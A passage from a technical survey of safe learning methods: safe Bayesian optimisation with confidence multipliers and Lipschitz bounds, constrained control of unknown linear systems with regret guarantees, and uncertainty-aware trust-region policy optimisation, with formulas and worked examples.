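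Noise adds a second term. Fiedler, Menn and colleagues (2024), in *On Safety in Safe Bayesian Optimization*, take a computable bound from Abbasi-Yadkori's doctoral thesis. For sub-Gaussian noise with variance proxy s² it is

β_n = B + √(ln det(I + K_n/s²) + 2 ln(1/δ)).

With probability at least 1 − δ, the intervals then contain f at all settings and all steps. Half the log-determinant is the information gained from the tests so far. For the linear kernel aᵀa′, f(a) = aᵀθ, the norm of f is the length of θ, and the formula reduces to the self-normalised bound for linear regression.

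With B = 10, s = 0.1 and δ = 0.01, β_n is 14.3 after 100 tests at a single setting, and 20.1 after 20 tests so far apart that none is informative about another. The constant 2 is far below B alone.

### Why implementations used a constant

In *Safety in safe Bayesian optimization and its ramifications for control*, Fiedler, Menn and Trimpe (2025) report that every earlier implementation they know of replaced the valid multiplier with a heuristic, usually a constant such as 2, though some used 3 or 4. They suggest this is because the bound in the original SafeOpt paper has large numerical constants, and a later, tighter bound depends on γ_n, which is hard to compute.

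The number 2 is close to 1.96, the normal quantile for 95 per cent. Zhang, Park and Simeone (2023), in *Bayesian Optimization with Formal Safety Guarantees via Online Conformal Prediction*, state that if f were a random draw from the Gaussian process, the interval at a given setting would contain f(a) with probability 2Φ(2) − 1, or 95.4 per cent. But a real machine has one fixed function, which may be unlike a typical draw, and the learner checks many settings at many steps. Berkenkamp and colleagues acknowledged that a constant roughly limits the risk per test, not the risk over the whole run.

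### 2,862 unsafe runs out of 10,000

Fiedler and colleagues tested the shortcut on 100 artificial functions, each defined on the range from −2 to 2 and with norm 10. They built the functions by combining basis functions of a squared exponential kernel with random weights. For each function, they generated 10,000 data sets of 100 noisy measurements and checked whether the interval with β_n = 2 contained the whole function. On average, it failed in 2,727 of the 10,000 data sets, with a standard deviation of 3,882 across functions. This wide spread means the constant almost always worked for some functions and usually failed for others. The measurements came only from inputs between 0 and 1, while the check covered the full range, so some of the failures may have been far from any data.

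A confidence interval can fail to contain f at some point without leading to an unsafe test, so they also ran SafeOpt. They set the safety threshold 0.2 standard deviations below the function's average and gave the algorithm the correct kernel and a Lipschitz constant 10 per cent above the function's steepest slope. On one function, 2,862 of 10,000 runs included at least one unsafe test.

That function was the worst of the 100, with violations in 28.62 per cent of runs. This rate is far from typical even for these artificial functions, which averaged 3.95 per cent. But since no function exceeded 28.62 per cent, at least 14 of the 100 must have had violations to produce that average. An engineer with one machine cannot tell beforehand whether its function is one of these.

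The experiment cannot give a failure rate for real machines. Its functions had a norm five times the multiplier, whereas without noise a multiplier of 2 would be valid for any function with norm up to 2. However, the test used the correct kernel and the steepest slope, which real users rarely know, so in that respect it was easier than practice.

### Using the valid formula

The most direct response is to compute β_n from the formula. Fiedler and colleagues call this version Real-β-SafeOpt and ran it on the same 100 functions with three values of the norm bound B. Final performance is how far the function's value at the learner's best guess rises above the threshold, as a fraction of the distance from the threshold to the function's maximum.

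| Multiplier | Unsafe runs, average | Unsafe runs, worst function | Runs that never started | Final performance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Constant 2 | 3.95% | 28.62% | 1.93% | 88.75% |
| Formula, B = 2.5 | 0.86% | 13.38% | 3.16% | 88.76% |
| Formula, B = 10 (true norm) | 0 | 0 | 30.40% | 82.45% |
| Formula, B = 20 | 0 | 0 | 68.34% | 76.69% |

With B set to the true norm, no run had violations, but in almost a third of the runs the intervals were too wide for exploration to start. Doubling B raised that share to more than two thirds, so engineers cannot simply choose a very large bound to be safe.

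This version still requires a norm bound that nobody can verify, because the norm depends on the whole function, including regions the learner must never visit. For many kernels, the norm can be written as a kind of energy that gives extra weight to high frequencies. This helps with intuition, but Fiedler and colleagues know of no practical case where anyone has turned engineering knowledge into a number for the bound, B. The kernel must also be right. When they set its length scale four times too large, violations returned even with the valid formula.

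### Replacing the norm with a slope limit

Fiedler and colleagues' own proposal, LosBO (Lipschitz-only safe Bayesian optimisation), removes the Gaussian process from the safety check. It needs a Lipschitz constant L and a limit E on the size of the noise. If a test at a_t gave the result y_t, then f(a_t) is at least y_t − E, and for any other setting

f(a) ≥ y_t − E − L·|a − a_t|.

The algorithm adds setting a to the safe set when the right-hand side is at least h. With h = 0, L = 1 and E = 0.1, a result of 1.0 at setting 2 means that every setting from 2 to 2.9 is certain to be safe, provided L and E are correct. The Gaussian process only helps choose which safe setting to test next, so a poor β_n can slow learning but cannot cause a violation.

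The safety check uses each measurement separately rather than averaging them, so repeating a test helps only when the new result is higher than all earlier ones at that setting. If the noise often comes close to its upper limit, the highest result minus E approaches the true value, as in set-membership estimation. However, Fiedler and colleagues set E to twice the true noise limit in their experiments, because otherwise a safe setting close to the threshold could produce a reading below it and trigger a false alarm. This extra margin does not shrink with more tests.

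On the 100 functions, LosBO had no violations, failed to start in only 0.018 per cent of runs and reached a final performance of 90.9 per cent. It is not proven to explore everything it safely could. It was given a slope limit, L, calculated from the true function, which a real user would not have. Fiedler, Menn and Trimpe suggest taking L from physical knowledge or detailed simulations. Estimating it on the machine is circular, because the tests used to estimate it must already be safe.

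### Estimating the norm from data

In *PACSBO*, Tokmak, Schön and Baumann (2024) determine the norm bound B from the data. Their algorithm generates thousands of random functions that agree with the measurements up to noise and calculates the norm of each. It then requires B to be at least the average of these norms plus a margin from Hoeffding's inequality. In an example with a true norm of 1, the smallest acceptable B was 5.71 after 5 measurements, 2.96 after 20 and 1.71 after 50. More data can thus narrow the intervals by reducing both σ_n and B.

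The guarantee requires the random functions to have, on average, at least as large a norm as the true function. This assumption can fail if the true norm is very large, there are few measurements, and the random functions vary too little.

Tokmak, Krishnan and colleagues (2025), in *Safe exploration in reproducing kernel Hilbert spaces*, replace the average with a high quantile. With 1,000 random functions and the paper's settings, the method can discard roughly the 80 largest norms and use the largest remaining one as its bound. If the true norm is a random draw from the same distribution as the others, this bound covers it with probability at least 90 per cent, at a confidence level of 99 per cent.

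That condition is the part that measurements cannot verify, because they cannot rule out a narrow dip between two tested settings. A function with such a dip can have a much larger norm than one without it. Tokmak and colleagues acknowledge that the condition amounts to a prior belief about f. In their check, the method underestimated the norm of only 2 of 200 functions, but they built those functions from random kernel bumps too, so the check provides little evidence about functions from real machines.

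They also estimate separate norms in small cubes around the tested settings, because a function can be smooth where it is safe and very steep near the limit. For example, the system x_{t+1} = ax_t slowly returns to zero for a = 0.9999 but moves away exponentially for a = 1.0001. A single norm for the whole range would include this jump and make the learner too cautious everywhere. On a real rotary pendulum, the method tuned two entries of the balancing controller in 30 iterations without an unsafe test.

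### Controlling the violation rate

Zhang and colleagues drop all assumptions about f and accept some violations in return. Their method, SAFE-BOCP, uses online conformal prediction, which widens or narrows intervals according to how often earlier ones failed. After each test it updates a running score,

new score = old score + η·(e − α₀),

where e is 1 if the test was unsafe and 0 if it was safe. The step size η and the target α₀ are constants. For scores between 0 and 1, the next multiplier is the normal quantile Φ⁻¹((1 + score)/2). At a score of 1 or more the multiplier is infinite, and the learner returns to the settings it knew to be safe at the start.

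Suppose the engineers allow violations in 10 per cent of 50 tests and choose η = 1 and a starting score of 0.9. Zhang and colleagues' formula then gives α₀ = 0.08, and the first multiplier is 1.645. If the first test is unsafe, the score rises to 1.82 and the learner must use known safe settings for the next 11 tests. After that the multiplier is 1.92. If the first 11 tests are all safe, the multiplier falls almost to zero. The method therefore takes larger risks until a test is unsafe, and it tends to use up the allowed violations.

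Without measurement noise, the limit of 5 violations in 50 tests holds with certainty for any function, even if the Gaussian-process model is wrong. With noise, it holds with a chosen probability, and the engineers must know a bound on the noise tail. The method also assumes that the machine survives each violation and can return to its starting settings. That assumption may be reasonable when a violation spoils a batch of product, but not when it destroys the machine.

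### Local averages and their fixed bias

The computation time of basic Gaussian-process regression grows with the cube of the number of tests, so doubling the data makes it eight times as long. In *Safety and optimality in learning-based control at low computational cost*, Baumann, Kowalczyk and colleagues (2025) replace Gaussian-process regression with the Nadaraya–Watson estimator, a weighted average of the results from all tests within a distance λ of *a*.

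Such a weighted average has a smoothing bias as well as noise, because f varies within the distance λ. Each nearby value of f differs from f(a) by at most Lλ, so the bias is at most Lλ.

Murali, Deka and Baumann (2026), in *Computationally efficient safe exploration in reinforcement learning*, give a radius that holds at every step and at all M points of a grid. With N nearby tests of equal weight it is

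r = Lλ + (s/N)·√(2(1 + N)·ln(2M√(1 + N)/δ)).

The table uses L = 1, λ = 0.1, s = 0.2, M = 1,000 and δ = 0.05.

| Nearby tests N | Smoothing bias Lλ | Noise term | Radius |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.100 | 0.322 | 0.422 |
| 100 | 0.100 | 0.102 | 0.202 |
| 1,000 | 0.100 | 0.034 | 0.134 |
| 10,000 | 0.100 | 0.011 | 0.111 |

The noise term falls roughly as 1/√N, but the bias does not, because the differences between f(a) and the nearby values can all have the same sign and then do not cancel. This is a particular danger at the edge of the safe set, where the learner has tested only on the safe side. If f decreases towards the edge, every nearby tested value is higher than f(a), so the average makes the edge look safer than it is, even after many more tests on the same side.

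When there are two settings to tune and the tests are evenly spread, halving λ halves the bias but leaves only a quarter of the tests within range, which roughly doubles the noise term. Baumann and colleagues keep λ fixed during a run, so at the start the user has to choose a target precision larger than Lλ.

In exchange, the calculation is fast. In Baumann and colleagues' version, the amount of computation grows more slowly than the number of tests. In simulations of a seven-joint robot arm that had to avoid an obstacle, this version's safe set grew faster than SafeOpt's, though a different L or kernel could change that result. Murali and colleagues store three running sums at each grid point, two for the estimate and one for its radius. A new measurement changes only the sums at grid points within distance λ, so an update takes the same time however much data the learner already has.

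An algorithm published in September 2026 is designed for a learner that must travel between the places it tests, such as a rover on Mars. It adds a place to the permitted set only if the rover can reach it and return through safe terrain. On real Martian terrain data, the algorithm found nearly three times as many safe places as a Gaussian-process method, in much less time and without violating the safety constraint. It still needs a known slope limit L and assumes that the outcome of each move is known exactly.

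## Controlling an unknown dynamical system within limits

When SafeOpt tunes a robot, every test starts from the same position, so one test does not affect the next. Most machines run continuously, and each input changes the situation in which the controller must choose the next one. The linear model from the earlier sections describes such a system:

x_{t+1} = Ax_t + Bu_t + w_t.

Here x_t is the state (a vector of d measured quantities, such as positions and speeds), u_t is the input, and w_t is random noise. The learner must keep the state within limits while estimating A and B.

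### Parameter error in the next state

From least-squares estimates Â and B̂, the learner predicts the next state as Âx_t + B̂u_t. This prediction differs from the true mean by

(A − Â)x_t + (B − B̂)u_t.

The state and the input multiply the parameter errors, so the same estimates predict well near zero and badly far from it.

If a room is x degrees above its target temperature, its next deviation is ax + bu + w, where u is heating or cooling. Suppose the estimates are 0.9 for a and 1 for b, each with radius r = 0.05. The predicted mean may be wrong by 0.05 × 1.5 = 0.075 degrees at x = 1 and u = −0.5, and by 0.6 degrees at x = 8 and u = −4. Reducing the 0.6-degree margin to 0.075 degrees takes 64 times as much data.

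A strong correction also adds uncertainty. Suppose the expected next deviation must stay between −3 and 3, and noise has pushed the room's deviation to x = 5. If the learner knew a and b, it could use any input from −7.5 to −1.5. With r = 0.05, the range shrinks to between −6.9 and −1.84. With r = 0.5, staying below 3 requires cooling of at least 8, but staying above −3 allows at most 3.3, so no input is safe for every plausible model. For r below 1, a safe input exists only if the deviation is at most about 1.58/r. Because r shrinks as 1/√n, the range of states from which the learner can certainly recover grows as √n.

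### A filter for proposed inputs

The safety filter of Farokhi and colleagues makes the smallest change to a proposed input that lets it pass a tightened test, and it works with any controller, even a reinforcement learner that ignores safety. For an input u and a limit hᵀx ≤ c, where h has length 1, the test is

hᵀ(Âx_t + B̂u) ≤ c − d·β_n·√(|x_t|² + u_max²)/√λ_min − s·√(2d/δ).

The first margin covers model error. It depends on the self-normalised radius β_n, the length of the current state, the largest available input u_max and the smallest eigenvalue λ_min of the information matrix, which here combines past states and inputs. The second margin covers noise whose variance is at most s² in every direction. The permitted risk per step is δ.

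Under persistent excitation, the model margin falls as √(log n/n). The table shows this margin for a system with two state variables and one input of size at most 1, with s = 0.1 and δ = 0.05. The regression penalty is λ = 0.01, the combined length of A and B is at most 2, and every eigenvalue of V_n is 0.1n + 0.01.

| Steps n | Model margin at x = 0 | Model margin at state length 5 |
|---|---|---|
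| 100 | 0.47 | 2.40 |
| 1,000 | 0.16 | 0.82 |
| 10,000 | 0.05 | 0.28 |
| 100,000 | 0.02 | 0.09 |

The noise margin is 0.89 in every row. It is this large mainly because Farokhi and colleagues assume the noise is normal but bound it with Markov's inequality, which uses only the noise's average squared size. For a single limit, the normal quantile gives a margin of 0.20 at the same risk. At δ = 0.001, Markov's inequality gives a margin of 6.3 and the normal quantile gives 0.33. A second version of the filter estimates the noise covariance from data, which helps when s is a loose bound, but it still relies on Markov's inequality.

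The printed formula for β_n also has two errors. In the regression bound of Abbasi-Yadkori and colleagues, the factor in front of the square root is R, where R² is the variance proxy. The filter paper uses its variance bound s² there instead of s, which makes the noise term ten times too small when s = 0.1. It also divides the determinant by λ^(d/2), but the exponent should be (d + m)/2 because V_n also has rows for the m inputs. In the table's setting at n = 1,000, the printed formula gives β_n = 0.26, and the corrected formula, which the table uses, gives 0.80. The factor d is also larger than necessary. It comes from adding the errors of the model's d rows, and taking the square root of the sum of their squares would give √d.

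Since the guarantee covers only one step at a time, the noise risk accumulates over a run. To keep the total noise risk over 100 steps at 2.5 per cent, each step can be allowed a risk of 0.025 per cent. This raises the noise margin to 8.9 with Markov's inequality, but only to 0.35 with the normal quantile.

The guarantee also assumes that at least one input passes the test. Since the filter looks only one step ahead, it can accept an input that leads to a state where nothing passes. Farokhi and colleagues describe a variant that plans several steps ahead, which makes this less likely, but the variant adds the margin only to the first planned state. They leave open when a feasible plan now ensures one at the next step. One difficulty is that new data can move the estimate and make some models plausible again.

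Control barrier functions keep a system within its limits by restricting how fast it may approach them. Let h(x) be a function that is non-negative exactly at safe states. The controller must choose an input for which the predicted next value of h, minus a noise margin, is at least (1 − η)h(x), with η between 0 and 1. *Sample-efficient Safe Learning for Online Nonlinear Control with Control Barrier Functions* (Luo, Sun and Kapoor, 2022) applies this to nonlinear systems whose unknown part is a weighted sum of known features. Its noise margin grows as the square root of the logarithm of the run length.

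Model error weakens their guarantee. If this error can lower h by e at each step, then in the worst case h settles at −e/η, the solution of h = (1 − η)h − e. With η = 0.1 and e = 0.01, the system may end up 0.1 beyond the limit, as measured by h. To keep e small from the start, Luo and colleagues assume that data collected beforehand give accurate predictions for all states and inputs. Their learner also restarts from the same state in every episode.

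### Random inputs use up the margin

Designers can also guarantee safety for a whole run by choosing a controller that keeps every future state within the limits. Before learning starts, Dean and colleagues compute a controller that is safe for every model in an initial uncertainty set, and they add bounded random inputs to it. After T steps they fit the model and design the final controller. Searching directly for the gain K of a controller u = Kx is hard because the worst-case limits are not convex in K. They therefore optimise the system's responses to past disturbances, in which the limits are convex, and recover the controller from those responses.

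The room shows how safety restricts the random inputs. Under u = Kx, each deviation is a + bK times the last one, plus new disturbances. Suppose the estimate of a + bK is 0.5, with an error of at most e, and b is at most 1. If the noise never exceeds w_max and the random input never exceeds η_max, adding up all past disturbances gives

|x| ≤ (w_max + η_max)/(1 − 0.5 − e).

Let w_max = 1 and let the limit on |x| be 3. The random input can be as large as 0.5 with an exact model, but only 0.2 with e = 0.1. With e above 1/6, even a controller with no random input fails the test. The learner can therefore explore less when its model is less accurate, and this slows learning. The estimation error after T steps is proportional to 1/(η_max√T), so a learner restricted to 0.2 needs about six times as many steps to reach the same error as one that can use 0.5.

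Dean and colleagues tested their method in a simulation with two states that each had to stay between −8 and 8, and inputs that had to stay between −4 and 4. With initial model errors of up to 0.1, their controller could safely add random inputs of up to 0.5. They also computed how much the extra caution raises the control cost after learning. At model errors of 0.05 or more, no controller met the stricter limits used in their analysis. At errors of 0.03 or less, the added cost was close to zero.

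### Why caution raises the regret

In the linear-quadratic regulator without limits, a small error of size r in the gain adds a cost of order r² per step, because the cost is flat at its minimum. A safety margin of size r usually adds a cost of order r, because the best safe controller often lies on the limit, and moving away from it raises the cost roughly in proportion to the distance.

This difference changes how long the learner should explore. Suppose it explores for N of T steps with random inputs of fixed size, so that r is about 1/√N afterwards. Without limits, the regret is of order

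N + T/N,

which is smallest at N = √T, where it is about √T. With a safety margin it is of order

N + T/√N,

the same trade-off as for Safe-LUCB when the limit binds, so the regret is at best of order T^(2/3).

Dean and colleagues' theorem bounds the cost of the final controller, not the regret, though later papers credit them with T^(2/3) regret. The bound has one term that falls as 1/√T and another for the performance lost to the stricter limits. They could not characterise the second term in general, and the T^(2/3) rate follows only if that term falls as fast as the first.

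Li, Das and colleagues (2021), in *Safe Adaptive Learning-based Control for Constrained Linear Quadratic Regulators with Regret Guarantees*, prove T^(2/3) regret for a learner that improves its controller during a single run. The learner works in episodes that double in length. In an episode of length L, it adds random inputs for about L^(2/3) steps and then switches them off. Leaving them on throughout would increase the regret. With random inputs of size η, the regret per step would be of order η + 1/(η√T). The best choice, η = T^(−1/4), gives total regret of order T^(3/4), or about 32,000 for a million steps.

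Switching suddenly between controllers during a run can also break a limit, even if each controller is safe on its own, because the state still carries the effects of the old one. Li and colleagues therefore change the controller in small steps, passing through an intermediate controller that is safe under both the old and the new confidence set. They tighten the constraints by separate margins for model error, random inputs, these gradual changes and the controller's finite memory of past disturbances.

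### Exploration caused by the limits

Data from a fixed linear controller can be used to estimate only a + bK, but limits can force the controller to apply an input other than K times the state. Suppose a = 0.9, b = 1 and K = −0.5, and the expected next deviation must not exceed 2. At x = 1, 2 and 4 the controller applies −0.5, −1 and −2. At x = 6 it would apply −3, but the expected next deviation would then be 2.4, so it has to apply −3.4. Inputs like this last one make it possible to estimate a and b separately without added randomness.

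If the noise often pushes the state into the region where the limit changes the input, the errors in a and b both fall as 1/√t. Schiffer and Janson (2024) call this "free exploration" in *Stronger Regret Bounds for Safe Online Reinforcement Learning in the Linear Quadratic Regulator*. A margin that adds 1/√t to the regret at step t adds only about 2√T over the run.

If the noise is too small to push the state to the limits often, the limits hardly affect the cost and a method for the unconstrained problem is good enough. The algorithm explores for about √T steps with a known safe controller, which gives estimates accurate to about T^(−1/4), and then decides whether the noise is that small. Schiffer and Janson (2025) present the resulting √T regret bound in *Foundations of Safe Online Reinforcement Learning in the Linear Quadratic Regulator*. The bound holds for any sub-Gaussian noise whose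 distribution the learner knows. No algorithm can have a better rate in general, because the unconstrained problem is a special case.

Schiffer and Janson also compare the learner with a stronger competitor than Li and colleagues do. Li and colleagues measure regret against the best linear controller that never breaks the limits. With unbounded noise, the only linear controller that always keeps the expected next state within the limits is K = −a/b, which cancels the state completely. Schiffer and Janson use truncated linear controllers, which follow u = Kx unless the expected next state would cross a limit, in which case they put it exactly on that limit.

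The guarantee covers the expected next state. To keep the actual state within limits, engineers have to tighten each limit by a noise quantile. For a total risk of 5 per cent, with normal noise and limits on both sides, that quantile is 4.06 standard deviations over 1,000 steps and 5.45 over a million. The proofs cover only systems with one state variable and one input, with no limit on the input.

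### Turning a chance constraint into a covariance limit

Hutchinson, Jiang and Alizadeh, in *Rate-Optimal Regret* (April 2026), prove √T regret for any number of states and inputs. They use a chance constraint and assume normal noise with known covariance W. Let y_t be the vector that contains both the state and the input. The constraint is

P(αᵀy_t ≤ β) ≥ 1 − δ at every step,

where β is now the limit, not a confidence multiplier. If y_t is normal with mean zero and covariance Σ, then αᵀy_t has variance αᵀΣα, and the constraint becomes

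αᵀΣα ≤ β²/Φ⁻¹(1 − δ)².

For the room with an upper limit of 3 and a risk of 5 per cent, the variance of x must be at most 9/1.645² = 3.33. With noise of variance 1 and ρ = a + bK, the long-run variance of x is 1/(1 − ρ²), so ρ can be at most 0.84. At a risk of 1 per cent, the largest ρ is 0.63.

In this form, the covariance limit and the average cost are both linear in Σ, so the learner first chooses a covariance matrix and then derives the controller from it, as a linear feedback rule plus random inputs.

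For the system to sustain a covariance Σ, the state part of Σ must stay the same from one step to the next, which means it must equal [A B]Σ[A B]ᵀ + W. The learner only has estimates of A and B, so it allows a discrepancy proportional to the average of yᵀV_n⁻¹y under Σ. This is the squared length from the regression margin, averaged over the states and inputs that the controller would produce. Among all matrices that pass this looser test and satisfy the covariance limit, the learner picks the one with the lowest cost. With high probability, the best safe controller also passes the test if it leaves a small extra margin, so the chosen cost is at most that controller's cost. The learner can find this matrix efficiently by solving a semidefinite program, a type of convex problem.

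The optimistic choice may break the limit under the true model. The learner therefore also defines a pessimistic set, which contains the matrices that satisfy

αᵀΣα + μ·(average of yᵀV_n⁻¹y under Σ) ≤ ξ,

where μ is a confidence multiplier and ξ is slightly below β²/Φ⁻¹(1 − δ)². It then scales back, as in linear bandits, by mixing the optimistic covariance with the estimated covariance under zero input until the mixture is in the pessimistic set.

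Suppose the constraint limits the size of a motor's input, with ξ = 3.3. The optimistic choice has an input variance of 3.3 and an uncertainty margin of 0.5. Zero input has variance 0 and a margin of 0.2. A weight φ on the optimistic choice is safe if 3.8φ + 0.2(1 − φ) ≤ 3.3, so the largest safe weight is 0.86. When more data have reduced both margins to a tenth, the largest safe weight rises to 0.98.

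Mixing covariances also adds random inputs. Suppose the optimistic choice is u = −0.5x, with a state variance of 1.5, and the state variance under zero input is 2. An equal mixture of the two covariances gives a gain of −0.21 plus a random input with variance 0.11.

#### Why the learner ignores its newest data

The covariance limit is equivalent to the chance constraint only if y_t is normal, and learning can make it non-normal. If the gain K_t depends on the latest disturbance w_{t−1}, the product K_t x_t contains the square of w_{t−1}, so the next state is no longer normal.

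Hutchinson, Jiang and Alizadeh therefore base each controller only on data that are at least τ steps old. Given the history up to step t − τ, the gains for the next τ steps are fixed numbers. The current state is then a linear function of the normal disturbances since then, so it is conditionally normal. The state at t − τ still affects its mean, but this effect decays exponentially, so a delay of order log T is long enough. For example, if each deviation is 0.8 times the last, about a millionth of the effect remains after 62 steps.

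The covariance also takes time to follow a change of controller. The algorithm moves its target covariance a fraction ζ of the way towards the new one at each step, so the true covariance lags by an amount of order ζ, apart from logarithms. The learner has to lower ξ by about the same amount, which adds about ζT to the regret over the run. A smaller ζ needs less margin, but the learner then takes about 1/ζ steps to reach each improved controller. This delay occurs only about log T times, because the algorithm computes a new covariance only when the determinant of V_n has doubled. The two sources of regret balance at ζ = 1/√T, which gives the extra margin of order 1/√T and adds regret of order √T.

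The pessimistic margin adds about the same amount. Its multiplier μ is of order √T, but the averages of yᵀV_n⁻¹y add up to only a logarithmic amount over the whole run. These averages reflect errors only in the directions the controller uses, so the learner doesn't need accurate estimates of A and B in every direction, and about √T initial steps with random inputs are enough.

### Guarantees compared

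The table leaves out logarithmic factors.

| Work | What must stay within limits | Noise | Guarantee | Performance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dean and colleagues | State and input, for every possible disturbance | Bounded | Every step, if the model error bounds hold | Final controller's cost gap, 1/√T plus the cost of stricter limits |
| Li and colleagues | State and input, for every possible disturbance | Bounded | All steps together, with high probability | T^(2/3) regret against the best safe linear controller |
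| Schiffer and Janson | Expected next state, one dimension | Sub-Gaussian, known distribution | All steps together, with probability tending to 1 | √T regret against the best truncated linear controller |
| Hutchinson, Jiang and Alizadeh | State and input, by chance constraint | Normal, known covariance | Each step separately, with probability 1 − δ | √T regret against the best linear controller under the same constraint |

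The 2026 result has the best rate in many dimensions, but its safety requirement is weaker. At δ = 0.05, the constraint allows an average of 50 violations in 1,000 steps. It also averages over the states the system may be in, so a controller with ρ = 0.8 and a limit of 3 meets the 5 per cent constraint even though its expected next deviation at x = 6 is 4.8. Schiffer and Janson's constraint would not allow this. It is still an open question whether √T regret is possible in many dimensions when the limits must hold for every disturbance.

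Hutchinson, Jiang and Alizadeh suggest Cantelli's inequality for noise that is not normal. It holds for any distribution with a given variance, but at a risk of 5 per cent it replaces the quantile 1.645 with √19, or 4.36. The room's variance would then have to stay below 0.47, which is impossible when the noise alone has variance 1.

### The first controller and the shortest useful run

All four methods need a safe way to operate the system before they have learned it. With a = 1.5 and no control, a deviation of 1 degree grows to more than 3,000 in 20 steps. Li and colleagues assume a known controller that stabilises every model in the initial uncertainty set. Suppose a is between 1.2 and 1.8 and the controller applies u = −kx. If b is between 0.7 and 1.3, any k from 1.15 to 1.69 keeps a − bk between −1 and 1. If b is between 0.5 and 1.5, no single linear controller works for every plausible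 model, because the largest a with the smallest b requires k above 1.6, while the smallest a with the largest b requires k below 1.47.

A stabilising controller must also keep the system far enough below its limits to leave room for the random inputs. Hutchinson, Jiang and Alizadeh assume that with zero input the system is stable and satisfies the chance constraint with some slack. If it doesn't, engineers can build a known controller into the system and let the learner choose corrections to it, but that controller must provide the same slack. Li and colleagues advise first collecting more data with a safe policy if the initial uncertainty is too large for their method.

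The regret rates apply to long runs, and the constants determine how long those runs must be. Li and colleagues require a first episode of order (m√d + d√m)³ steps. For a quadrotor with 12 state variables and 4 inputs, this is about 54,000 steps, not counting further constants and logarithmic factors.

The constants in the 2026 proof are far larger. The initial exploration phase must have a length proportional to √T, but one of the factors in that length is 300², and others depend on worst-case bounds for the state. By a rough calculation with one state, one input, δ = 0.05 and every other constant at its most favourable value, this phase would take up the whole run unless T exceeded 10⁴⁰, which is far more decisions than any real controller could make. Much shorter exploration may work in practice, but the theorem's guarantees of safety and regret would not cover it.

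## Limiting policy changes by the amount of data

The controllers in the previous section estimate a model of the system and derive a policy from it. Many reinforcement-learning methods have no model. Their policy is a neural network with thousands of weights, which the learner changes after each batch of experience in the direction that seems to increase the expected reward. One bad update can ruin a working policy, so some methods limit how much an update can change it. The policies within that limit form a policy trust region.

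### TRPO's fixed limit

The best-known method of this kind is Trust Region Policy Optimization (TRPO), which Schulman and colleagues published in 2015. Let x be the change in the weights and g the gradient of the expected reward. A small change then adds about gᵀx to the reward. But g describes the situations that the old policy meets, and a new policy will meet others. A bound by Achiam and colleagues subtracts a penalty for this error. For small changes it is approximately

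improvement ≥ gᵀx − C·√(xᵀFx), where C = γε/(1 − γ)².

The matrix F is the policy's average Fisher information, so xᵀFx measures how much the update changes the action probabilities. The discount factor γ sets the weight of future rewards. The number ε is the largest expected gain or loss, in any state, from following the new policy for one action and then returning to the old one.

At γ = 0.995, C is about 39,800·ε, and maximising the bound would give tiny updates. TRPO therefore drops the penalty and maximises gᵀx subject to a fixed limit,

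½xᵀFx ≤ δ.

The left side approximates the average KL divergence between the old and new policies. A common choice for δ is 0.01. If the policy draws a single action from a normal distribution with fixed spread, this value lets the mean action move by up to about 0.14 standard deviations.

TRPO's limit does not depend on the sample size, although TRPO has to estimate both g and F from samples. Suppose a policy has one weight, the true gradient is 0.1, and each sample of it has noise with standard deviation 3. With 100 samples, the estimated gradient has the wrong sign 37 per cent of the time. With 10,000 samples, this happens less than once in 2,000 updates, but TRPO takes a step of the same length in both cases.

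In practice, users collect large batches, often 5,000 to 50,000 steps per update. *Smoothing Policies and Safe Policy Gradients* (2019) concludes that TRPO is very efficient but cannot be considered safe.

### Adding the gradient's sampling error

Uncertainty-Aware TRPO (UA-TRPO), the method of Queeney and colleagues, starts from a confidence set for the gradient. If Σ is the covariance of one gradient sample, the set is the sub-Gaussian ellipsoid from the section on deriving the radius, centred on the estimate ĝ and with radius σR_n. The smallest value of uᵀx over all gradients u in this set is

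ĝᵀx − σR_n·√(xᵀΣx).

Putting this in place of gᵀx gives a lower bound on the improvement with two penalties:

ĝᵀx − C·√(xᵀFx) − σR_n·√(xᵀΣx).

The new penalty covers sampling error and shrinks as 1/√n. For very short steps, the penalty containing C becomes negligible because ε also tends to zero. The bound can then be positive for some update only if the confidence set excludes a gradient of zero. A learner that followed the bound strictly would leave its policy unchanged until it had enough data to identify a direction of improvement.

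Like TRPO, UA-TRPO replaces the penalties with a constraint:

½xᵀ(F + cR_n²Σ)x ≤ δ.

The constant c sets how heavily the constraint weighs sampling error, and setting c = 0 gives TRPO. As the sample size n grows, R_n² falls as 1/n and the confidence set for the gradient shrinks. This loosens the constraint, so the policy trust region grows.

The table shows this for a single direction in which the two terms are equal at 1,000 samples, with δ = 0.03.

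| Samples n | Longest step | KL divergence of that step |
|---|---|---|
| 250 | 0.110 | 0.006 |
| 1,000 | 0.173 | 0.015 |
| 4,000 | 0.219 | 0.024 |
| 16,000 | 0.238 | 0.028 |
| No sampling error | 0.245 | 0.030 |

The longest allowed step grows roughly as √n while sampling error dominates. As n increases further, the step levels off at TRPO's fixed limit, because more data about the old policy do not remove the error caused by new situations. The matrix Σ also changes the direction of the update by shortening steps along weights whose gradient is noisy.

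### Tests on simulated robots

Queeney and colleagues compared the two methods on four simulated locomotion tasks: Swimmer, Hopper, HalfCheetah and Walker2d. They ran each method 50 times per task with different random seeds. Each run lasted a million steps, with an update every 1,000 steps, so an update can use data from as little as one attempt at the task.

UA-TRPO and TRPO had about the same average performance on three tasks, and UA-TRPO did significantly better on Hopper. Reliability was measured by averaging the worst fifth of the runs. By this measure, UA-TRPO matched or beat TRPO on every task, and TRPO's worst runs on Hopper deteriorated as training went on.

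In another test, they shifted every entry of the estimated gradient by one standard error in the harmful direction. Both methods did worse, but UA-TRPO's average was 98 per cent higher than TRPO's on HalfCheetah and 66 per cent higher on Walker2d.

TRPO's proposed updates were also often larger than intended. Almost 40 per cent had at least twice the intended KL divergence, and almost 20 per cent had at least three times. These figures describe the proposals before TRPO checks each one and shortens it if necessary. The cause was the estimate of F. A small batch contains no information about many directions in a space of thousands of weights, and TRPO's update can move far along them. UA-TRPO's proposals were close to the intended size because it moves only in directions that its data cover. This restriction is separate from the penalty with R_n.

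### What remains of the 95 per cent guarantee

Queeney and colleagues used α = 0.05, but this does not mean that each update has a 95 per cent probability of improving the policy. Their algorithm always takes the longest step the constraint allows, even when the confidence set for the gradient contains zero.

The experiments also set c to 0.0006 rather than to the bound's value of σ²/C², which comes from combining the two penalties into one quadratic constraint. This made the average update as large as TRPO's, so that the comparison was fair. The parameter δ was chosen from three values by average performance.

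With about 5,000 weights, the confidence level hardly affects the radius. For d = 5,000 and α = 0.05,

R_n² = (5,000 + 245 + 6)/n,

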